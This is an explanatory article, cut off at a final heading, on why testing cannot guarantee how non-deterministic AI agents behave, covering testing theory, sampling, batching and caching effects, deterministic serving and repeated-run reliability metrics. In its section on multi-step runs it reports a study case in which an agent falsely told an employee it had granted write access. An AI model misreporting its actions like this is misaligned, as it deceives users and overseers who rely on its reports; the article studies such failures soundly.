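# Non-deterministic AI agents and irreversible actions: why testing before deployment cannot guarantee behaviour

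## What did testing guarantee in ordinary software, and what is different about an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model itself only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary program code finds the parts of that text that request an action, carries the action out, and adds the result to the model's next input. Companies use agents to write software, search records and answer customers, and they test them before release as they would any program. Pre-deployment testing means all the trials of an agent that take place before it has real users, data or money. What these trials can establish depends on a few assumptions that software testers have relied on for decades, usually without stating them. Agents satisfy those assumptions less well than ordinary programs do.

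### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses much the same example. A customer writes that order A173 arrived damaged. The model generates a tool call, a short structured request to outside software, with the name of the lookup tool and the order number. The shop's database returns the delivery date and price, which are added to the model's input, and the next tool call may issue a refund.

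Hydari and Iqbal describe each round of this loop as a move from one state to the next. The state includes the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model generates text from this state, the surrounding code extracts an action from the text, and the shop's systems carry out the action and return a result. The result updates the state, and the next round begins. The trajectory is the full sequence of outputs, tool calls and results in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents working on reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and that the effect of a flawed early step may appear only at the end.

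A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same complete input and state. Two identical messages from a customer are not the same complete input if the order database changed in between. A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for what the user sees as the same request. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense. This is a matter of degree. The shop can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the customer may have spent it.

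### What ordinary tests take for granted

The shop could also do without a model and have a programmer write the refund rule by hand:

```
refund(order, today):
    if order.already_refunded:              pay 0
    else if today - order.delivered > 30:   pay 0
    else:                                   pay order.price
```

A typical test gives this rule a $40 order, delivered ten days ago and not yet refunded, and checks that it pays $40. Why should success on that one order count as evidence about anybody else's? Bernot (1991), in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, answered with a formula:

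$$\text{hypotheses} + \text{success of the tests, via an oracle} \iff \text{correctness}$$

The hypotheses are claims about the program. If they are true, a program that passes the tests is correct. Bernot complained that testers usually leave them implicit. For the refund rule, they are easy enough to state.

One assumption is that a repeated test gives the same result. In *Testing can be formal, too*, a survey of the same body of theory, Gaudel states this as the assumption that the program's procedures behave like mathematical functions, unaffected by any internal state. The refund rule meets this assumption because it receives today's date as an input. If it read the computer's clock instead, a test that passed in March could fail in May with no change to the code.

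Another is that one input can stand for a whole class of similar inputs. Gaudel and Bernot both call this a uniformity hypothesis. For a program $P$, a required property $\Phi$ and a class of inputs $D$, it has the form

$$(\forall t_0 \in D)\;\big(P \models \Phi(t_0) \;\Rightarrow\; (\forall t \in D)\; P \models \Phi(t)\big)$$

If the program handles any one member of the class correctly, it handles them all correctly. A tester of the refund rule would treat deliveries from 0 to 30 days ago as one class and older deliveries as another. The tester would try day 10, then days 30 and 31, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundaries. Anyone who can read the code can check this reasoning, since the rule compares dates exactly once.

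The hypothesis can still be false. Bernot wrote a small program for a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. The program keeps a hidden count of the items added since the last removal, and whenever that count is exactly one, a request for the top item returns the stack's height instead. A natural-looking set of checks never brings the count to one, so the checks miss the bug.

The remaining assumption is that there is a known correct answer to compare the result with. Testers call the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour the oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. For the $40 order, the shop's written policy determines the correct answer. Finding an oracle is harder for other programs, such as those in numerical analysis, where Gaudel notes that people may not know the right result for every input. Barr, Harman and colleagues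 found in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that many systems have no automatic oracle, so a person has to check the results by hand.

### Ordinary software was never proved correct by testing

Conventional testing did not deliver certainty either. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has $2^{54}$ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore sample only a negligible fraction of the inputs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a tester can find bugs this way but can never establish that none remain.

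Testing can show the absence of bugs in a function with few enough inputs to try every one, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, so the claim is not universally true. The refund rule comes close to being such a function. Order ages from 0 to 3,650 days, each with the already-refunded flag on or off, make 7,302 cases, which a computer can run in well under a second. The price adds no cases because it passes through the rule unchanged. But most programs are more like the multiplier, or have even more possible inputs, so a tester cannot try them all.

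Dijkstra's remedy was to use the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Someone reading the refund rule does this when they notice that it makes only one comparison of dates. That structure gives them reason to believe the uniformity hypothesis, under which three tests can replace thousands. Much of engineers' confidence in tested software comes from combining tests with code that somebody can read.

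Ordinary software can also behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose a customer double-clicks, and two copies of the refund rule run at the same moment. Both check whether the order has been refunded before either records its payment, so the shop pays twice. In most trials one copy would finish before the other started, and the test would pass. Lampson (2023), in *Programming Concurrent Systems*, explains that programs whose parts run at the same time are non-deterministic because after any step by one process, any other process may act next. Programmers deal with this by making groups of steps atomic, for example with a lock that keeps the second copy waiting until the first has finished, so that the combined program behaves as though its parts ran one after another. Where that is not possible, Lampson advises doing a formal proof or expecting a bug.

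Concurrent programs can also vary from run to run, but unlike agents they have a well-understood source of variation and standard ways of confining it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* and judge that non-determinism in conventional software is usually controllable or open to analysis. Confining variation matters because testing is worthwhile only when some assumptions about the system are credible. In lecture slides, Gaudel (2017) gave determinism as an example of such an assumption and remarked that there is no sensible way to test a system that might be "any demonic system", roughly one free to misbehave in whatever way the tests happen to miss.

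### What an agent weakens

Bernot's formula also implies that if an incorrect program passes its tests and the oracle's verdicts were correct, at least one hypothesis about the program was false. For the refund agent, several hypotheses could be false.

One obvious difference is that an agent's behaviour may not be repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal describe how, for the same customer message, one run of a support agent may ask a clarifying question, another may check the account first, and a third may recommend passing the case to a human. Huo and colleagues compare the consequence to a flaky test, which passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed the system. The causes range from deliberate random sampling of tokens to details of the servers, and some can be controlled. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a run is exactly reproducible if the model, input, settings, state of the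 random-number generator and numerical environment are all the same.

Even if the shop made its agent fully deterministic, so that the tested message about order A173 produced the same $40 refund every time, the next customer would phrase the complaint differently, and the successful test doesn't establish what the agent would do then. The loss of uniformity is therefore arguably more serious than the loss of determinism. Ma and colleagues observe that small changes in a prompt or its context can noticeably change the output. The tester who chose day 10 to stand for day 11 could point to a line of code to justify the choice. No such line shows whether the agent will treat a message about a broken vase the same way if it also mentions a birthday tomorrow. Engineers typically treat the model as a black box, and Dijkstra thought it impossible to demonstrate convincingly that a mechanism is correct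 while treating it that way.

Testing every input is also impossible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of twenty tokens. They are counting possible outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to a customer's message of about fifteen words. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that no customer will send, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

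Testers make a related assumption when they check small cases and trust that large ones will behave alike. Gaudel and Bernot call this a regularity hypothesis, and it is also shaky for agents. Huo and colleagues report that even leading models have trouble maintaining the quality of their reasoning over long inputs, so a shop that tests its agent on conversations of five messages has weak grounds for trusting it on conversations of fifty.

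Cowan, who leads AI and data science innovation at the bank NatWest, keeps the two problems apart by asking two separate questions about a system: whether it varies when it runs, and whether its correctness rests on logic or on measurement. A conventional fraud detector trained on past transactions usually gives the same score for the same transaction, yet only measurement on representative data can show how often the score is right. A randomised method for estimating pi is the opposite case, varying from run to run while resting on a sound mathematical argument. Systems built on generative models vary and also depend on measurement. (Cowan is too generous to the older technology in writing that well-defined unit tests will always catch its failures. Dijkstra's multiplier is enough to refute that.)

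Agent testing still has a partial oracle. A database records whether the shop paid $40 or $400, and some agent benchmarks check such records. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines one that runs a reference sequence of tool calls, compares the resulting database with the one the agent produced, and searches the agent's reply for required phrases. The phrase search, unlike the database comparison, depends on the language of the reply. The database comparison cannot detect actions that only read data, so an agent that opened three other customers' orders before issuing the correct refund would still pass this check. Huo and colleagues argue for testing whole trajectories because many failures are visible only there.

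An agent's conduct along the way is harder to mark than a payment because more than one behaviour can be correct. Asking a clarifying question may be as good as looking up the order at once, and a refusal can be worded in many acceptable ways. Huo and colleagues write that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Developers commonly use a second language model as the judge, but *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a faulty judge, or test oracle, can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, so the judge needs testing too. The pass mark may also be below 100%. As an example of a test suited to language models, Ma and colleagues suggest giving a code-writing model 100 descriptions of a function that all mean the same, and expecting correct code at least 95% of the time. That may be tolerable where a programmer reviews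 the code before using it, but a refund agent that met the same standard could pay the wrong amount five times in a hundred.

Much of any agent is conventional code, such as the program that connects to the database, checks the format of a tool call or retries after a timeout. Ma and colleagues conclude that established testing methods still work on that part.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who ask whether testing can guarantee an agent's behaviour may have any of three things in mind, and the answer depends on which.

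A proof covers all of a program's behaviour. For the hand-written refund rule, it might establish that no order, on any date, leads to a payment above the purchase price. Dijkstra argued in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that a convincing proof was the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly. But a proof only shows that a program conforms to its specification, which may be wrong or may depend on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. Critics of agents are right that testing before deployment cannot guarantee behaviour and that a proof is missing. Most ordinary software has no proof either, but engineers can at least use the code to go beyond the tests.

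A statistical bound is an upper limit on how often failures occur, with a stated level of confidence. The shop might be able to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred requests like those in its trials end in a wrong payment. Tests can support this claim even though the agent's behaviour varies between runs, because the claim is about a rate. But it holds only for the conditions the shop sampled, and the shop cannot use it to predict which customer will receive a wrong payment.

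An enforced limit is a rule that ordinary software applies outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking actions and their arguments before execution, especially where money, customer records or security are at stake. The shop could build its hand-written rule into the refund tool, so that a request to pay $400 on a $40 order fails. Because the rule is only a few lines of code, the shop can test it exhaustively or prove it correct, provided that it also adds the lock against double payment. But the rule would still allow a $40 refund to a customer whose parcel arrived intact.

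## Why does the same agent act differently on the same request?

A customer who falsely claims that a parcel arrived broken might get a refund from the shop's agent on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday for exactly the same message. Hydari and Iqbal sort the possible causes by the layer where they arise. The software may pick the model's words partly at random. The servers that run the model may do their arithmetic in a different order. The shop's own code may give the model different background text or interpret its reply differently, and the order database may have changed overnight. Hydari and Iqbal add business outcomes as a last layer, though a wrong refund results from variation that began in another layer.

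These causes need different remedies. Using the same random numbers on every run won't prevent differences caused by a changed database row, and a shop that freezes its test database can still get different answers when the server is busy.

### From one token to a different refund

In Hydari and Iqbal's account, each round of the agent's loop has the form

$$\text{state} \to \text{output} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{new state}$$

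The observation is whatever the shop's systems return, such as a delivery date. Deliberate randomness enters at the output step, when the software generates the text.

To choose a token, the model first computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The network does not branch at random while doing so. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a standard model applies the same layers in the same order each time, and that the long "reasoning" some models write before answering is simply more tokens, chosen in the same way. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

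$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. In Hydari and Iqbal's example the model chooses among four actions, with invented logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (A real tool name usually takes several tokens, so in practice two runs part at the first token that differs.)

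| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate to a person | Ask for details | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At a temperature of 1, the segment for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637, and the segment for denying the request runs from 0.981 to 1.

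Suppose the message about order A173 arrives twice, and the agent starts in the same state both times, so the model computes the same probabilities. In the first run, the software draws 0.50, which selects the lookup. The shop's code gets the price, $40, and the delivery date, ten days ago, from the database and adds them to the state. In the next round, the agent issues a $40 refund. In the second run, the software draws 0.99, which selects the denial. The code closes the case without checking the database, and the customer gets no refund. With these probabilities, about one run in 52 would go straight to a denial at a temperature of 1, and about one in 1,260 at 0.5.

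One changed token also affects every later one, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In the agent's loop, a different action returns a different observation, which in turn affects later choices. Small chances of choosing a less likely option add up over a run. If an agent made five choices in a row with the probabilities in the top row of the table, it would choose the most likely option all five times in only about half of its runs.

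Many of these departures are harmless, and asking for details may serve the customer as well as an immediate lookup. But agents can also take different actions and still reach the same conclusion. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on an invented financial record that contained a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but in only one it also called a tool that escalates the case to a human, a difference that would not show up in a comparison of the final decisions.

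A run that uses sampling can still be repeatable. The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that always produces the same series from the same starting value, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal consider two copies of a model that start with the same context and seed. Both compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token, so their contexts still match at the next step and every step after it. This reasoning depends on equal contexts producing equal logits, which they often don't on a shared server.

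### Why temperature zero is not enough

Developers who want consistent answers commonly set the temperature to zero. Because the formula divides by the temperature, most software handles zero as a special case and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random choice of tokens, so in principle the output should be the same every time.

Adding the same numbers in a different order often gives a different total on a computer, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1230, because 1230 + 4 = 1234 rounds back to 1230 each time. Adding them in pairs gives 1240,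 because the first pair rounds to 1230, the second makes 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240. Real hardware works in binary and usually keeps more digits, but it has the same problem. The lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all of them tiny.

In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a graphics processor (GPU) multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and produced identical bits every time. The lab uses this result to argue that a popular explanation for why a server changes the order of addition is mostly irrelevant to language models. According to that explanation, a GPU has many cores working at once, and the order depends on which core finishes first.

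The order changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of the hardware. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each request needs the sum of four numbers and the GPU has two processors. If only one request is waiting, the software splits its sum between the processors, which compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests are waiting, there are enough to keep both processors busy, so each processor computes whole sums, adding the numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the first method gives 1240 and the second gives 1230. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's refund can, in principle, depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment, even though no information passes between them.

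The server would produce the same outputs if the same set of requests arrived together again. But a user cannot see or control the other requests in that set, so the service is non-deterministic from that user's point of view.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence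 that batching caused the variation.

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so we can learn little from this experiment about whether the variation matters. Changes in load can also alter final answers. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so load mostly affected which problems the model got wrong, not how many. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in a small reasoning model. With greedy decoding, its accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. They attribute this to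 small early rounding differences that grow over a long chain of reasoning.

An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and to save time many servers reuse stored intermediate results for the part they have already processed. This reuse, called prefix caching, can change the order of the arithmetic, as batching can. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test of this on 80 multi-step tasks for a tool-using agent, with greedy decoding, a fixed seed and only one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens. With caching on, the agent took a different course from the uncached run on 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model, the server software and the number format. The first difference typically came within the first four of about ten requests, early enough to affect many of the later ones.

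When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs also repeated exactly. So the server's output depended only on the request and the cache left by earlier requests. The server did not reset that cache between runs by default. The agents used fairly small models that completed few of the tasks with or without caching, so the experiment cannot show whether caching makes agents fail more often. On a separate set of mathematics problems, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect.

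Rounding matters mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports how often caching changed one model's chosen token at different gaps between the two highest logits. The token changed at 14 of the 33 positions where the gap was between 0.03 and 0.1, at 4 of the 629 where it was between 1 and 3, and at none of the 8,038 where it was above 3. Rounding would therefore be fairly unlikely to change the token in the refund example, where the gap is 1.15. Only about 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, but an agent that writes a thousand tokens would produce about six with a gap that small.

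Compression can make an agent's behaviour less consistent. Operators often store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of tasks on which caching changed the agent's course rose from 37% at 16 bits to 83% at four. Near-ties were hardly more common, but the disturbance from caching was larger. It shrank back to about its 16-bit size when the experimenters ran the compressed weights through ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. An operator that tests the full model and then deploys a compressed one may therefore get less consistent behaviour than it saw in testing.

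### What deterministic serving costs

Server software can now remove most of this variation, though the first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses from a smaller model in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improving one kernel.

SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for a prompt and the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes sampling repeatable even at temperatures above zero. It slowed responses by about 34% on average, so LMSYS recommended it mainly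 for debugging and reproducibility.

These deterministic modes do not cover everything that a server can vary. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define serving as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state receive bit-identical logits at every position that both runs reach. This is stricter than requiring the same words. They then varied the batch, the way the server divided up a long prompt and its use of stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison, and SGLang's passed with one of two attention kernels. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes showed mismatches in every category of test. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since the developers may never have promised to meet this definition.

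Qin and colleagues proved that Vosti, their own server software, meets the definition. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of 14,000 lines. It shows that neither scheduling nor the reuse of stored results can change a request's logits, and a separate program checks that the kernels always do the same operations in the same order. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. However, it works on a single GPU and is slower than the standard modes, and the proof assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct. The guarantee also does not cover the quality of the answers, since, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that returned zero for every logit would be deterministic too.

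Zhao and colleagues sought a faster method, which keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batch. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. In one test with 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active, so the designers intend CoRun for large offline jobs. It would suit a shop running thousands of trials overnight better than one answering a few customers.

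Detent, from November 2026, comes closest to normal speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the result because the software uses it to choose which kernel to run. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. On two models, each spread over four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. (The upper figures are far above SGLang's original 34% because the models, hardware and loads were different.) If the traffic changes, Detent can take about four times as long with a poorly matched setting as with a well-tuned one. The outputs also match only within one deployment, so moving to a different number of GPUs can change them.

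Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to regard non-determinism as unavoidable, at least for companies that run their own models. Companies that rent a model depend on the provider's servers. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial providers accept a seed but describe the resulting determinism as best-effort, because their equipment can change.

### Variation outside the model

Even with perfectly deterministic serving, an agent could grant a refund on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday for several reasons. One is that the context, the text that the shop's code assembles for the model, can differ even when the customer's message is the same. It may include the date, the refund policy, a list of tools and notes from earlier conversations. If the agent keeps such notes, Tuesday's context includes Monday's message, and the agent may reasonably treat a second identical complaint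 differently.

Next, the shop's code has to turn the model's text into an action. It may reject a malformed tool call and prompt the model to try again, or pass the case to a human after a timeout. The outcome can then depend on how long a server took to respond, or on which version of the code was running. In Khatchadourian's experiments, for example, if the program that ran the agents could not find a permitted decision in the model's text, it recorded a default, which for the data-repair tasks was "quarantine". The records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model wrote, so some of the agreement between runs may have come from the parser.

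Finally, the tools return live information. A database row changes, a web page goes down, or a colleague has already issued the refund by hand. The shop may then want a different action, since an agent that acted the same way after the colleague's refund would pay the customer twice. Khatchadourian therefore separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter holds the environment fixed. Saving the tools' earlier responses is not enough for a controlled replay, or for replaying an incident later, because the agent may make a call that it did not make the first time.

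Even with simulated tools, requesting a temperature of zero and a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that an agent will repeat its decisions. Khatchadourian used these settings to run two open models eight times on each of 50 invented compliance cases. Qwen 2.5 7B reached the same recorded decision in all eight runs on every case. GPT-OSS 20B did so on 43 cases. In three of the other seven, its decision varied even though it called the same tools in the same order every time. Agents with the same nominal settings can therefore differ a good deal in how repeatable they are, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

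### Would a deterministic agent be a predictable one?

Randomness makes a passed test unreliable, but the shop could remove it from its tests. If the shop runs its own model on deterministic servers, uses a fixed seed, freezes its code and simulates its tools during tests, a test that passes once will pass every time. This would restore the first assumption behind ordinary testing, that repeating a test gives the same result. Failures would also recur, so a developer could change one instruction and see whether that fixed the problem. Hydari and Iqbal recommend controlled runs for this kind of diagnosis.

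But determinism guarantees the same response only when the entire input is identical. A differently worded complaint from the next customer is a new input, and so is the original message on a different date or with one row changed in the database. The agent's response to each new input is fixed, but the shop doesn't know what it will be, so it still lacks grounds for the uniformity hypothesis.

Randomness and unpredictability are different properties. A process is random if its complete input and state do not determine the outcome, and unpredictable if nobody can work out the outcome in advance. A fair die is random, but a casino can predict its takings over a million throws quite accurately. A deterministic agent has a fixed outcome for every message, but the only known way to find that outcome is to run the agent. The hand-written refund rule is neither random nor unpredictable, because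 anyone can read it and work out what it will pay.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They converted the prompt "The capital of France is" into the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B works with, and adjusted those numbers until the two leading candidates for the next token were nearly tied. They then made a grid of further adjustments, none larger than about one part in a hundred million, and recorded which token won at each point. Even without sampling, about 16% of neighbouring points had different winners, and the winners formed some 800 separate patches instead of two smooth areas. A test at one point on this grid therefore could not reliably predict the result at the next.

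Islam and colleagues deliberately chose a near-tie for this experiment. Away from such points, most of their tiny adjustments had no effect. They also found that with larger changes, the content of the change outweighs the rounding errors. Rewording a complaint changes the input far more than any adjustment on their grid, so the experiment does not show that agents respond chaotically to paraphrase.

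Rounding errors do not always grow. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports experiments on a loop that feeds a small model's numerical output back into the model. The experiments compared pairs of runs that differed only in how the GPU grouped the work into batches. Where the loop behaved chaotically, 190 of 192 pairs drifted apart, but where it settled into a repeating cycle, 182 of 192 stayed close together for all 1,500 steps. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this disturbance, but in a chaotic loop a difference between two GPUs would typically grow just as fast, so runs would be repeatable only until the hardware was replaced.

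Greedy decoding can hide a weakness from a tester. Suppose that, for a particular message, the model assigns a probability of 51% to a refund and 49% to a denial. If the shop samples at a temperature of 1 and repeats the test twenty times, it will almost certainly see both outcomes and learn that the case is borderline. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, it will see twenty refunds. A slightly different message might make a denial more likely than a refund, and then every customer who sent it would get a denial, however often they tried again. A dishonest customer could also reuse wording that had obtained an undeserved refund, because it would work again under the same conditions.

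The shop could predict a deterministic agent's response perfectly by first running a second copy on the same input. But that input includes the customer's message and the current contents of the database, which the shop has only once the agent is in use.

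## How consistent are agents when a task is repeated?

Suppose the shop tests its agent once on each of 100 refund cases, and the agent gets 90 right. The agent might always get those same 90 cases right and the other ten wrong. Or it might have a 90% chance of success on every case, so a second round of tests would again produce about ten failures, but mostly on different cases. The shop can find out which is true only by running each case several times. Researchers published several large experiments of this kind in 2026.

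### At least one success, or every success

Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, traces pass@k to 2021 research on models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. If every run of a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

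$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. The agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will probably also fail at least once.

The better measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer can ask a model for eight versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is the better measure there. The shop can't discard a wrong refund in the same way. If eight customers send the same complaint, the agent runs once for each of them, and pass^8 is the probability that it handles all eight correctly.

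For a set of tasks, testers calculate pass^k for each task and then take the average. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. In the shop's 100 cases, the agent that always fails on the same ten has a pass^8 of 90%, while the agent with a 90% chance on every case has a pass^8 of 43%. These are the extremes for that average. In general, for an average success rate $\bar p$, pass^k always lies between $\bar p^{\,k}$ and $\bar p$, but the average alone doesn't determine where.

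### Many steps in one run

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a run. If a task needs $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $s$, and one failure makes the whole run fail, the run succeeds with probability $s^n$. Software agents often take more than 40 steps. A 40-step run would succeed 67% of the time if each step were 99% reliable, and 13% of the time if each were 95% reliable. To finish 90% of such runs correctly, the agent would need to get each step right 99.74% of the time.

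This calculation assumes that the agent cannot recover from an error and that the risk at each step is independent, and neither is generally true. An agent can read an error message and try something else, so much depends on how well it recovers. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents from 18 models on simulated business tasks. On average across the 14 models in their breakdown of failures, about 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for write access. The tool rejected the agent's request because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission and granted the new one, but it falsely told the employee that it had granted write access and ended the conversation.

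Longer runs are not necessarily worse either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 difficult programming tasks. The typical number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across models and had little relation to their scores. If every step carried the same fixed risk of ruining the run, the models that took the most steps should have done much worse. Some of the extra steps may have been checks that caught earlier mistakes.

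The risk can also be higher than multiplying failure rates suggests if agents' failures are correlated. Suppose the shop has a second agent review every refund, and each agent misses 10% of bad ones. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% of bad refunds would get past both. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. In the worst case, the reviewer misses the same bad refunds as the first agent, and 10% still get past both.

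### Separating consistency from accuracy

The most detailed study of agents' consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

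Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which removed the deliberate randomness in word choice but not the other causes of variation. To test the agents under worse conditions, the team repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In other runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned.

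To measure consistency separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues took the share $p$ of successful runs on each task and gave the task a score of

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. If the agent succeeds on four runs out of five, $p$ is 0.8 and the task scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$. One success in five also scores 0.36. Two or three successes score 0.04, and five or none score 1.

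A high score therefore does not mean that the agent is good. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the results of the two benchmarks, gives the 15 agents outcome-consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on only 16.7% of attempts, scores 0.80, the fifth-highest figure, because it fails so regularly. The bottom of the scale is also a little misleading. An agent that succeeded or failed on the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because short series of tosses often come out lopsided. (Scores quoted from the study's first version are too low. Its formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous, and the team corrected this after readers pointed it out.)

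### What the Princeton study found

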